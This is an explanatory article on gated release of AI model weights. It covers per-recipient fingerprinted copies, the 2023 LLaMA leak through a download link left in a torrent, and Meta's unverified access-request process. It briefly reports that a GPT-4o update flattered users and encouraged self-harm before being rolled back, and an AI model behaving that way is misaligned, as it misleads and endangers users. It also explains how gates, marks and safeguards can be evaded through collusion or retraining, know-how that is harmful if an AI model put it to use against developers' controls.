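# Gated Distribution of Model Weights, Per-Recipient Copies and the 2023 LLaMA Leak

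## What are gated weights and per-recipient copies?

Gated distribution is a way of releasing an artificial intelligence model in which people can download the model itself only after they identify themselves, accept a licence or receive the developer's approval. Meta distributes its Llama language models this way, and Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, lets any developer gate the models they upload. Every approved person currently receives the same file. A stricter version, still mostly a research proposal, would give each person a slightly different file, called a per-recipient copy, so that the developer could tell whose copy had leaked.

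### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

When people download a model, they download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights until those predictions are good, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Yet the finished weights are only a large file. The biggest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and takes up about 750 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run and modify the model without its developer's involvement.

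Developers who keep the weights on their own servers can withdraw a model or reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights were downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw that model. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users but does not affect copies already stored or posted elsewhere. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Thinking Machines favours open release and calls open-weight models public goods, but its *A Safe Path to Open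 Weights* also describes their release as irreversible.

### From hosted access to open download

Most leading American laboratories avoid the problem by not releasing the weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how the models stay on the laboratory's machines and customers pay for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) without releasing the weights.

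At the other end of the range, anyone can download the weights. In July 2026 the American AI company Thinking Machines put the full weights of its Inkling model on Hugging Face, Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The model has 975 billion weights and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Willison's *Inkling* (2026). *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls releases "non-gated downloadable" when anyone is free to download the available components. A few projects also publish the training data and code.

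Gated download falls between these. Hugging Face's *Accessing Private/Gated Models* uses Meta's Llama 2 as its example of a repository that users need permission to enter. The term "open-weight model" usually covers both gated and ungated releases, provided the public can get the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, lists the gated Llama 4 beside the ungated DeepSeek R1.

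Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treats gating as separate from the choice between hosting a model and offering it for download. A developer can restrict who uses a hosted service or who downloads the weights, but gating is stronger on a hosted service because the developer can revoke access later. Solaiman calls gating for downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism" because approved people can send the weights to others, but does not dismiss it, since it is still a barrier to sharing.

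Developers have used such barriers for years. In 2022 Meta offered OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. Meta wanted to let academics study a large model without opening it to everyone.

A gate can also be temporary. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers consider controlled download for approved users as an alternative to unrestricted release. It cites GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Publishing the weights ended any control over who held the model.

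### The gate, the delivery and the file

Gated distribution has three layers that people often conflate: a decision about who may download the weights, a technical means of giving that person access, and the weight file itself. Suppose Marta Kovač, a fictional linguist at a university in Zagreb, wants a Llama model.

The gate is the decision to grant or refuse access. If Kovač goes directly to Meta, she fills in a form with her details, including an email address, picks her models and accepts their licences, according to Meta's *Getting the models*. She can also go through Hugging Face, where a model's owner can turn its page into a gated repository by switching on access requests. On that route, according to *Getting the models*, Meta reviews her information, which can take a few days, and then emails her that she has access. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, which covers the equivalent system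 for data, specifies that access always goes to individual users, never to a whole organisation. Kovač is now a licensee, and the developer has a record of what she typed into the form, which may be false if nobody checked it carefully.

On the direct route, Meta delivers the weights by emailing Kovač a personal download link, a web address with the permission built into it. The link expires after 24 hours or five downloads, and she can ask for a new one. Links of this type generally work for anyone who has them. *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, AWS's guide to its version, calls them bearer tokens, meaning that possession is enough. Amazon's server checks the expiry time when a request arrives, so a download that starts just before the deadline can finish after it.

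On Hugging Face, Kovač's software instead sends an access token, a secret string tied to her account, with each request. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains that she can limit a token to particular repositories. With either method, the server's operator can log which link or account downloaded which files, and can revoke access. Revoking access blocks further downloads but does not affect copies already downloaded.

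Kovač currently gets the same file as every other licensee, and Meta's download process relies on this. It uses a tool that computes a checksum, a short code derived from the contents of a file. Any change to the file, even to a single weight, changes the checksum. If Kovač's checksum matches the one on Meta's list, her download arrived intact. Every other licensee gets the same checksum, so a match identifies the model but not whose copy it is.

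Now Kovač copies the folder to a portable drive for a colleague, who posts it on a file-sharing network under a pseudonym. The developer's database still has her application, and the server's log may still show her download, but neither is connected to the circulating file. Her download link has expired, and it would be traceable only if she had left it in the folder. That is easier to do than it sounds, because a surviving copy of Meta's 2023 download script has a line at the top where the user pastes the link. Otherwise, the developer can confirm with a checksum that the weights are genuine, but can narrow the source only to everyone who ever downloaded them, which could mean 10,000 licensees.

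A per-recipient copy would shorten the list to one name. It contains a mark, a hidden difference that identifies its recipient but barely changes the model's behaviour. The developer keeps a register of which mark went to whom, and traces a leak by recovering the mark from the leaked copy and looking it up. The register can be simple, since twenty binary digits are enough to number a million recipients.

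To trace leaks, the developer could alter one weight in each recipient's copy and record the resulting checksums. But a copy's checksum would no longer match once someone converted the file to another format or trained the model a little further. A useful mark has to survive these changes, so researchers spread it over many weights or tie it to secret behaviours.

Papers call the marks "fingerprints" or "watermarks", but "watermark" can also mean a signal in the text a model generates, or a signature that is the same in all copies and proves only who made the model. Casper and colleagues separate watermarks that identify a model from those that identify a single instance of it. Only the second kind would distinguish Kovač's copy from the other 9,999.

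### Accountability and containment

One reason to issue individual copies is to identify who leaked a model. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) points out that a developer who proves ownership of a leaked model still does not know which licensee to pursue. Its example is Meta's first LLaMA, which appeared on a file-sharing network within days of its release to approved researchers. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes fingerprinted copies of image generators as a way to track unauthorised redistribution, and notes that recent methods usually produce a new copy by adjusting the weights, without retraining. Licensees who know their copy is marked may also be more careful with it, though this deterrent effect has not been measured.

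Tracing leads to the recipient on record, who may not be the person who leaked the file. In the example, the colleague posted the file, but the mark would lead to Kovač. The developer could also be the source of a leak. In *ZK-Trace* (2026), a marking scheme for networks that monitor interference with satellite navigation, the server keeps the copies it issues, so nobody can tell from the mark whether a copy leaked from the server or the client.

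The other reason to give each recipient a different copy is to contain attacks. Customers of a commercial program normally run identical copies, so an exploit that works on one installation usually works on every installation of that version. The same is true of identical models. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with self-driving cars. An attacker buys a car, tries thousands of slightly altered road signs on it until it misreads one, and puts that sign where other cars will pass. If the cars all contain the same model, they all misread the sign.

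Zhang and colleagues then tested copies that differed from one another, using image classifiers and a set of German traffic signs. They trained copies separately from different random starting points. In one type of attack, 6.5% of the altered images that fooled one copy also fooled another. Separate training takes a lot of computation, so they also tried adding a different component to each buyer's copy of a single trained model. The component creates decoy weaknesses that draw the attacker's search towards errors specific to that copy. The share of altered images that also fooled another copy fell to 0.5%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.8% to 95.3%.

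These numbers come from a setting where buyers could give the model images and see its answers but could not read its weights. Zhang and colleagues assume the seller keeps the weights on a server or seals them inside hardware. Under gated download, a licensee has the weights on disk and could look for the added component and remove it.

Copies made from one original also share its faults. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, write the weak spots of buyer *i*'s copy as *O* ∪ *Aᵢ*, where *O* is inherited from the original and *Aᵢ* is added for that buyer. An attack in *O* works on every copy. For downloaded language models, containment is therefore a hypothesis with some encouraging results from a related problem. Even if it worked, it would protect only other people's running systems and would not stop a licensee from retraining their own copy to remove its safeguards. A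 method for doing that would probably work on all the copies, because it does not depend on the small differences between them.

### Why the developer must control who gets a copy

Both purposes fail if one person can quietly collect many copies. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that an attacker might buy copies under several names, which has the same effect as several buyers pooling theirs. Researchers call both cases collusion. Someone with two marked files can compare them and look for the marks where they differ. Averaging the files also weakens the marks. Liu and colleagues designed their marks to survive averaging, but only up to a chosen number of pooled copies, so the developer needs a rough idea of how many one person could obtain.

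Containment also weakens when an attacker holds several copies. If a developer spreads *m* variants evenly among users, an attacker with one variant has a 1/*m* chance of holding the same one as a given victim, and an attacker with *n* different variants has an *n*/*m* chance. The added decoys complicate this calculation, but more copies still help the attacker. Zhang, Fang and Chang found that under the original method the success rate rose linearly with the number of copies the attackers held. Their improved version, which varies the strength of the decoys, kept the rate to around 15% even when attackers held many copies.

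Even one anonymous copy undermines accountability, because its mark leads only to a throwaway email address. The gate would have to tie each copy to a real person and limit that person to one copy. Present gates have less reason to limit downloads. Meta can allow five downloads per link and issue new links on request because a second identical file gives its holder nothing new. With individual copies, a repeat request would have to return the same copy, or an applicant could collect several different ones over time.

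The unmarked original must stay secret too. Liu and colleagues assume that only marked copies ever get out. If an unmarked copy gets out, anyone who wants to avoid tracing can use it instead, so a developer cannot usefully add marks to a model it has already distributed without them.

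## How did the LLaMA weights leak in March 2023?

The weights of LLaMA, Meta's first model of that name, leaked about a week after Meta announced the model. Someone posted them on a file-sharing network, along with the personal download link that Meta had issued to an approved applicant. Meta could have used that link to identify whose download had leaked, but it probably could not have done so from the weights alone, because it seems to have sent every recipient the same files.

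### From announcement to torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights (the download folders call the 33-billion version 30B). According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Meta reported that the 13-billion version outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many benchmarks, and it could run on a single data-centre chip that rents for a few dollars an hour. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft kept their newest models on their own servers, so outsiders had good reason to want LLaMA.

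Meta offered the weights under a licence for noncommercial research. In its announcement, quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said it would decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether to give access to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta emailed a link to those it approved. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, they were to paste the link into a script that downloaded the files. The code was public on GitHub.

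The weights may have leaked within about a day of Meta sending the first download links. On 1 March applicants were still asking on the GitHub page whether Meta had approved anybody. Early on 2 March, people who had just received links began complaining about the download script. By that evening the weights were on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Press reports differ by a day on the date of the 4chan post. The Verge and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* give Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* says it appeared in a thread about AI chatbots at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time (16:15 UTC) on Thursday 2 March, and identifies the poster only as "llamanon". Thursday is more likely, because a message on GitHub offering a torrent is timestamped 23:05 UTC that day.

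A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers instead of from a central server. Once enough people have the complete file, it stays available even if any one of them, including the original poster, stops sharing it.

The message on GitHub was a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files that its owners can accept or reject, titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". 80 Level described it as a proposal to replace the Google form with the torrent, and Analytics India Magazine took it as a dig at the application process. Anyone visiting the official page could read the proposal, so it advertised the torrent whether or not Meta accepted it. Three weeks later, the instructions for llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on ordinary computers, still directed people who needed the weights to that pull request.

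### The link inside the torrent

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, noticed about two days after the leak that the torrent contained more than the weights. He told the story in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and published the full transcript under his username, shawwn (2023).

Presser had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. He didn't want to wait, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One was the leaker's copy of Meta's download script, which still contained the leaker's personal link. Presser tried the link, and the weights began downloading directly from Meta at up to 220 megabytes per second. Within about half an hour he was experimenting with the model. He then posted on Twitter about his "secret cheat code".

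This mistake was easy to make because the pasted link stays in Meta's script after the download finishes. It had large effects because one link could fetch all 15 weight files for the four model sizes, along with the settings and the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces the model can process. The link contains an asterisk, which the script replaces with the name of each file in turn. The script sends no password or account name, so Presser needed only the link.

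The link also still worked more than two days after the torrent appeared. Under Meta's current limits, it would have stopped working before Presser found it.

The link had stopped working by 2:43 a.m. US Central time on 5 March. Presser said it failed within two hours of his announcement and concluded that Meta had shut it off. The timing makes that likely, although the link could also have expired automatically.

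Presser already had the files but needed somewhere to host them. Hosting companies usually charge for each gigabyte that leaves their servers, which can cost thousands of dollars when many people download a large model. He had run into this problem while distributing an earlier language model. But Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had launched a storage service called R2 that charges nothing for outgoing data. Presser left his friends at a party and went down to the basement to copy the whole collection to R2. According to the timestamps on his download page, the new copy was ready at 3:58 a.m., 75 minutes after he reported that the link was dead, though he remembered it as 90 minutes in the interview.

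The collection contained 235,164,838,073 bytes, or 219 GB counting a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes. A later version of the page in shawwn's *llama-dl* records a full download from R2 in 98 minutes. The other times below follow from the speeds Presser reported.

| Where the files came from | Typical speed | Time for all four models |
|---|---|---|
| The torrent, as of 4 March | 11 MB/s | about 6 hours |
| Meta's server, through the leaked link | 120 MB/s | about 33 minutes |
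| Presser's copy on R2 | 40 MB/s | 98 minutes |

Presser's tweet about the new copy passed 140,000 views within about a day, and he assumed thousands of people had used it. Shutting off the link had interrupted fast downloads for a little over an hour, but the torrent had kept running throughout.

### An identifier in the link, not the model

According to Presser, the leaked copy's unique identifier was in the download link, which was in a script, a small text file shared with the weights. Anyone who deleted the script had a copy with no known connection to any applicant. Some coverage gave the impression that Meta had marked the weights themselves. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the leaker had included a "unique identifier code in the leaked model", and that Meta had implemented this code specifically to track down leakers.

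The magazine's claim about Meta's purpose is also doubtful. A developer that wants only approved people to download its files needs some kind of credential, whether or not it intends to investigate a leak. A signed link is one such credential, and its usefulness as evidence may have been incidental.

Presser thought Meta could still find the leaker. He supposed that someone at Meta had generated a link for each approved applicant, and that the company could check its list for the one in the torrent. He had no inside knowledge of the system, and Meta never confirmed that it worked this way. But the search would have required only a record of which link went to whom, and it would be surprising if Meta had kept none. Presser also doubted a rumour that a Meta employee was responsible, because Meta had been sending links to outside researchers.

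So Meta probably had a lead, but only because the leaker had been careless, whereas a mark in the weights would not have depended on the leaker's carelessness.

### Did every recipient get the same files?

LLaMA's weights could in principle also have contained a hidden mark. The obvious test is to compare the files Meta sent to two recipients.

Presser compared his files with the leaked ones, but the comparison doesn't show whether Meta sent every applicant the same files. He downloaded the weights from R2 and opened the folder in a BitTorrent program, which checks each piece against checksums in the torrent. The program began sharing the files immediately, so they matched the leaked ones exactly. But Presser's files and the leaker's had both come through the same personal link, so they would have matched even if Meta had sent every other applicant something different.

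The checksums in Meta's download script do not show whether each recipient got an individual copy of the weights. For each model size, the script downloads a list of checksums through the recipient's personal link, as it does the weights, and then checks the weights against that list. If Meta had issued individual copies, it could have issued a matching list with each one, and the script would have reported no errors.

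Two software projects provide better evidence, because they relied on everyone having the same files. *Revert "Delete SHA256SUMS for now" (#429)* (Walter and Rusnak, 2023) restored a list of checksums to llama.cpp on 23 March 2023. Its 20 entries covered the 15 original weight files, four settings files and the tokenizer, but left out converted versions of the models until somebody could verify them. The project asked all users to check their downloads against this list before reporting problems with their model files, and a researcher with an individually marked copy would have failed that check.

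OpenAssistant, a project that built chatbots anyone could use, depended on identical files even more directly. Meta's licence prevented it from publishing its version of the 30B model outright. It instead published the XOR of its weights and the original LLaMA weights, a file that records a 1 where their bits differ and a 0 where they agree. Someone with the original weights could combine them with this file to recover OpenAssistant's model. Wherever their copy differed from the one OpenAssistant had used, the recovered weights would be wrong, so OpenAssistant listed the checksums that users' original files had to match.

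These projects show what their developers expected, but many of their users had never been approved to receive the weights. The llama.cpp instructions directed people who lacked the weights to the pull request offering the torrent. A list of checksums made from the leaked files would have worked for everyone who used the torrent, whatever Meta had sent its licensees.

The most direct comparison came from Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, who told The Verge that the leaked model matched the official version distributed by Meta. The article does not explain how he compared them. Comparing file sizes, or a few of the models' answers, could miss a subtle mark. If he compared checksums, and his official copy came through a different applicant's link than the leaked one, then Meta sent both recipients identical files.

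That is reasonably good evidence against individual marks, and it fits what the software projects assumed. Meta could still have marked a few selected copies, but it is not known to have said so.

### What Meta did about the leak

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Joelle Pineau, managing director of Meta AI, repeated the point about circumvention in a press statement. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the leaked files were authentic or where they had come from. It sent takedown notices to sites hosting the weights, and Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices.

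There is no public record of Meta naming, suing or otherwise punishing the leaker. A few days after the leak, Analytics India Magazine observed that Meta seemed to have taken no action and that the torrent was still available. Meta may have matched the link to an applicant and handled it privately. It never publicly identified even the kind of recipient responsible, whereas the French company Mistral did so after a leak in 2024.

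Meanwhile, people were making the weights much easier to use. The smallest model initially needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory, according to Analytics India Magazine, but users soon got it running on a consumer graphics card by storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. One user reported running the largest model the same way on a single data-centre chip for $1.50 an hour. Presser found that Meta's default settings let the model repeat itself endlessly, so early users had thought it was much worse than it was. He had published better settings by 7 March.

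A per-recipient mark would therefore have faced its first file conversions within days of the leak.

Opinions differed on how much harm the leak would do. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers who had looked for malicious uses of language models, replied that people had been predicting this for some time, but there were no documented cases. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that companies would find it harder to release things if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology.

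Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, made a different criticism in CyberScoop, saying that LLaMA was now "relatively closed to the public at large, but accessible to every malicious actor". Researchers who followed the rules still had to wait for approval, while everybody else could use the torrent. DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA* made a similar point using Stanford's Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The Stanford team withheld Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

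The same article reports that Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot that people prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, the example is awkward for supporters of gated distribution, because Meta had given him access and preventing leaks would not have stopped him.

### The senators' letter

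On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They were the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In their letter (Josh Hawley's Senate office, 2023), they accused Meta of releasing the model with "seemingly minimal protections". They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely and had apparently failed to carry out any meaningful risk assessment. The accompanying press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), also described Meta's vetting as minimal.

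The senators gave Meta until 15 June to answer questions that included:

- How many researchers had it approved, and what criteria had it used to select and vet them?
- What technical and administrative safeguards had it put in place to stop the weights from becoming public, and what others had it considered?
- Before the release, had it assessed how likely the weights were to reach unauthorised people, and what might happen if they did?
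- What had it done since to track the distribution and use of LLaMA? The senators asked for documents, including any takedown notices and cease-and-desist letters.
- Had it considered keeping the model on its own servers and offering researchers an API or a restricted testing environment?
- Had it changed its policies on sharing models because of the leak?

They asked for cease-and-desist letters, which was the closest they came to asking whether Meta had identified the leaker. They did not mention the personal link in the torrent.

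In the letter, the senators accepted that outside researchers can find and fix faults in a model when they have the weights, and that relying on a few closed systems could entrench large companies. But they argued that, at that stage of the technology, developers could update and control models more effectively by keeping them on their own servers.

The senators' examples of misuse were less convincing as evidence about the leak. They noted that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold conversations, and LLaMA was a raw model with no such training. An approved researcher would have got the same message from it. The senators also cited Stanford's decision to take down its Alpaca chatbot after it gave incorrect and troubling answers, but Alpaca came from a university team that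 was dealing openly with Meta. These examples support stronger safeguards in the model itself, but tighter control over who received the weights would not have prevented them. The senators' report of people using LLaMA to automate Tinder conversations was more relevant, though the harm was not serious.

No written reply from Meta appears to be public. When VentureBeat asked about the letter, Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". He did not answer the senators' questions about vetting, the number of people approved or the safeguards, so the letter produced little public information about how Meta had controlled access to the weights.

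It also did not persuade Meta to keep its next model on its own servers. Later in June, VentureBeat reported that the company was planning to make LLaMA available for commercial use. Fortune (2024) later recounted that the leaked version had become popular with developers, who liked that it was free and that they could modify it. Pineau and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted to release LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, much more widely because they believed outside developers would help improve it faster and at lower cost.

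## What do access requests for Llama 2 and later models check?

An access request for a Llama model confirms very little about the applicant. On Meta's site, it confirms that they can read email sent to the address that receives the download link, and on Hugging Face, that they can log in to an account. Both sites also require the applicant to accept the licence. Applicants enter their name, country, employer and purpose themselves, and these details are not verified. Meta can still reject applicants because of their answers, and some rejected applicants don't know why.

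### Applying on Meta's site and on Hugging Face

When Marta Kovač, the fictional linguist in Zagreb, applies on Meta's site, Meta tests only her email address, by sending the download link to it. If she invents an address, she never gets the link. But a throwaway address works as well as a university one, so the test shows only that she controls a mailbox.

An applicant needs an account to request access on Hugging Face. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* describes the steps for Llama 2. The applicant logs in, opens the model's page and expands a panel containing the licence. She then fills in her details, ticks a box to acknowledge the terms and presses Submit. Intel tells users to expect an approval email within one working day. She can make the request only in a browser, and by making it she agrees to share her username and email address with the developer. Once she has access, she can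 download the files in the browser or with a script that supplies her access token.

Developers can add their own questions to the request form. Hugging Face lists five kinds of field: a line of text, a tick box, a date, a country menu and a menu of custom options. Its sample form has fields for the applicant's company, country and purpose, and a tick box for agreeing to non-commercial use. None of these fields checks answers against an outside source, so an applicant in Croatia could choose Canada from the country menu.

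| Detail | Where it comes from | What the process confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Meta's form, or the Hugging Face account | On Meta's site, that the applicant can read email sent there |
| Hugging Face username | The account | That the applicant can log in to it |
| Name | The form, or the account's profile | Nothing |
| Country, employer, purpose | The applicant's answers | Nothing, unless the developer investigates |
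| Acceptance of the licence | A tick box or button | That somebody clicked it |

A developer could learn more about an applicant by comparing the email address with the claimed university, searching for the applicant's publications or checking names against sanctions lists. The network address of each request also gives a rough location, though a VPN (a service that relays traffic through another country) can disguise it. Meta reviews the information that applicants submit through Hugging Face but does not appear to have published what its reviewers look for.

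### Automatic and manual approval

Gating is off by default on Hugging Face. When a developer turns it on, the default setting is automatic approval, which gives any user the files as soon as they agree to share their contact details, without anyone reviewing the applicant. This process gives the developer a list of accounts and reminds users that the licence exists.

A developer that wants to choose its recipients has to switch to manual approval. Requests then stay in a pending list until the developer accepts or rejects them, and Hugging Face emails the developer about new ones immediately or once a day. The developer can also give access to someone who hasn't requested it.

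Meta has evidently used manual approval for at least some Llama models. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user complained that requests for several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models had been pending for a long time. Hugging Face lists requests as pending only if the developer has chosen manual approval.

A person may not read each request even when approval is "manual", because Hugging Face also lets developers list, accept and reject requests with a program. A short script could accept everyone who chose certain countries and reject everyone else, and applicants couldn't tell this from a human decision.

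Hugging Face grants access to individual accounts, so if 40 engineers at a company want to download a model, each needs a separate approval. But Meta licenses Llama to companies as well as people, and an employee can use the model under the employer's licence. The developer's list of approved accounts therefore shows whose licence each person is using only if the developer asked and the applicant answered accurately.

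One approval can also cover more than the applicant requested. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes a feature that lets a paying organisation bundle its models and datasets behind a single request. Anyone it approves for one of them gets access to all of them, including any it adds later. This saves time, but a developer could approve someone for a small model and, a year later, automatically give them a much more powerful one.

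For record-keeping, the developer can download an access report. For each applicant, it contains:

- the username and the name on the account's profile
- the email address
- the status of the request (pending, accepted or rejected)
- the date and time of the original request

This is a record of requests, so it would be of limited use in investigating a leak. It doesn't distinguish someone who got approval and never downloaded the weights from someone who downloaded them ten times. To tell them apart, the developer would need Hugging Face's server logs.

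### What a later rejection stops

A developer can reject a user at any time and without notice, even if it approved them earlier or uses automatic approval. The rejected user can no longer open the files and cannot apply again. A milder option is to cancel the approval and return the user to the pending list.

A rejection blocks new downloads but leaves old copies working. A rejection a month after Kovač downloaded a model would cause her trouble mainly if she used rented servers that downloaded a fresh copy every time they started. The licence would determine whether she could lawfully keep using her old copy.

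Downloaded copies also keep working when a developer withdraws a model from everyone. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta tells users who can no longer find Llama 3.1 70B among the downloads that Llama 3.3 70B is a better replacement.

To reject someone for misuse, Meta also has to find out about it. According to the FAQ, Meta cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out, unless they send it to Meta or publish it. In one of Meta's own examples, an electric company is considering using Llama to help manage Burlington's power grid, which the acceptable use policy prohibits because the grid is critical infrastructure. If the company went ahead on its own computers, Meta would have no technical means of noticing. Meta would have learned of the plan from the request form only if the company had declared it there.

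### Unexplained refusals

Some people have received different answers on Meta's site and on Hugging Face. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user reports that Hugging Face showed their request for Llama 3.3 as denied, but that they then got the model from Meta. Another user replied that Meta's employees decide these requests and that Hugging Face does not normally intervene, although it's not clear how that user knew. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao asked Hugging Face to copy across Meta's approval for academic research and was told that the two approvals are probably independent.

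If that is right, someone refused on Hugging Face may still be able to get the same files from Meta. The outcomes could differ for innocent reasons, such as an applicant giving fuller details on one site. But Meta probably did not refuse the Llama 3.3 user because it considered them dangerous, since it had supplied the model to them anyway.

Similar complaints appeared in 2026 about SAM 3.1, a Meta model that finds and outlines objects in images. landrock0720, an independent researcher, wanted to label pictures of industrial materials. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, they asked Meta to review their request by hand or return it to the pending list so that they could correct it. They had to ask publicly because Hugging Face doesn't let a rejected user apply again.

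hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, gave their affiliation as Harbin Institute of Technology and their purpose as research on robots that handle objects. They asked whether Meta needed more information. One possible explanation is that the institute has been on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it, since 2020. If Meta does refuse people for this reason, it depends on them naming their institution truthfully.

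These posts cannot show how often Meta refuses people, because applicants who get in rarely write about it. But they illustrate a weakness of refusing people based on unverified answers. An honest applicant who is refused has to appeal to the developer and wait, while a dishonest one can open another account with a new email address and give different answers.

### The European exclusion

Kovač would also be denied the rights to Llama 4 because she is based in Croatia, which is in the European Union. Meta's acceptable use policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 withhold the rights to multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU, and the Llama 4 models are multimodal. The exclusion began with Llama 3.2, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is dated 25 September 2024.

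The rule depends on where the licensee is based, and not on where the weights or the user are. Meta's FAQ works through several cases, which would apply in Zagreb as follows:

- Kovač cannot use the model for her own projects, because she lives in the EU. She can use a finished product that contains it.
- Her neighbour works from home for a company in Boston, which employs him directly. He can use the model for the company's work but not for his own purposes.
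- The Boston company can open an office in Zagreb and have its developers there work with the model. It can also sell products containing the model to customers in the EU.
- If the company has a separate Croatian subsidiary, the subsidiary cannot take part in developing or distributing those products.

Meta cannot enforce this rule with a country field. Kovač and her neighbour would both truthfully choose Croatia, but Meta's terms exclude her and allow him to use the model at work. To apply the rule properly, Meta would have to know who employs each applicant, where that employer has its principal place of business, and whether the applicant wants the model for work, and applicants can lie about all three.

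Anyone whose plans the licence prohibits can ask Meta for an exception by sending a detailed request. Meta considers these requests "on a case-by-case basis", the phrase it used in 2023 to describe how it assessed every application for the original LLaMA weights.

### Meta's release policy from 2023 to 2026

The original LLaMA was for selected researchers. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it kept an application form but opened the model to businesses as well, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Applicants no longer had to show that they were researchers with a good reason to have the weights, so the form became mainly a record of who had accepted the terms.

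This record was incomplete because Meta also distributed Llama through partners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and let licensees pass the weights on. Meta's FAQ gives the example of a developer who adds Llama 3.2 to a library of downloadable models. In that example, Meta requires the developer to include the licence and a short notice with the files, but not to identify the people who download them. Copies that people can download without an access request can therefore be lawful.

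In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a leading proprietary model, without its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from the Llama family. Mark Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

The first of these was Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion weights, and Meta trained it to learn from a larger model, Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private work on people's own computers. Its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. Willison's *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

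Muse Glimmer appears to be ungated. A script needs an access token to download from a gated repository, but the instructions in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* go from installing the download program to fetching the files, with no login step. Meta may have assumed that its readers were already logged in. A gate would achieve little anyway, because under Apache 2.0 the first person granted access could legally publish the weights for everyone else. Later that month, the page for Meta's *muse glimmer* collection showed a figure of about 521,000 beside the main model, apparently its downloads, and without a gate Meta has no list of the people who made them.

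Meta had a safety reason for treating Muse Glimmer more lightly. The model was generally less capable than Muse Spark, and Meta's rules for "Frontier AI" did not apply to it. Meta still assessed the model's risks and rated them moderate or lower.

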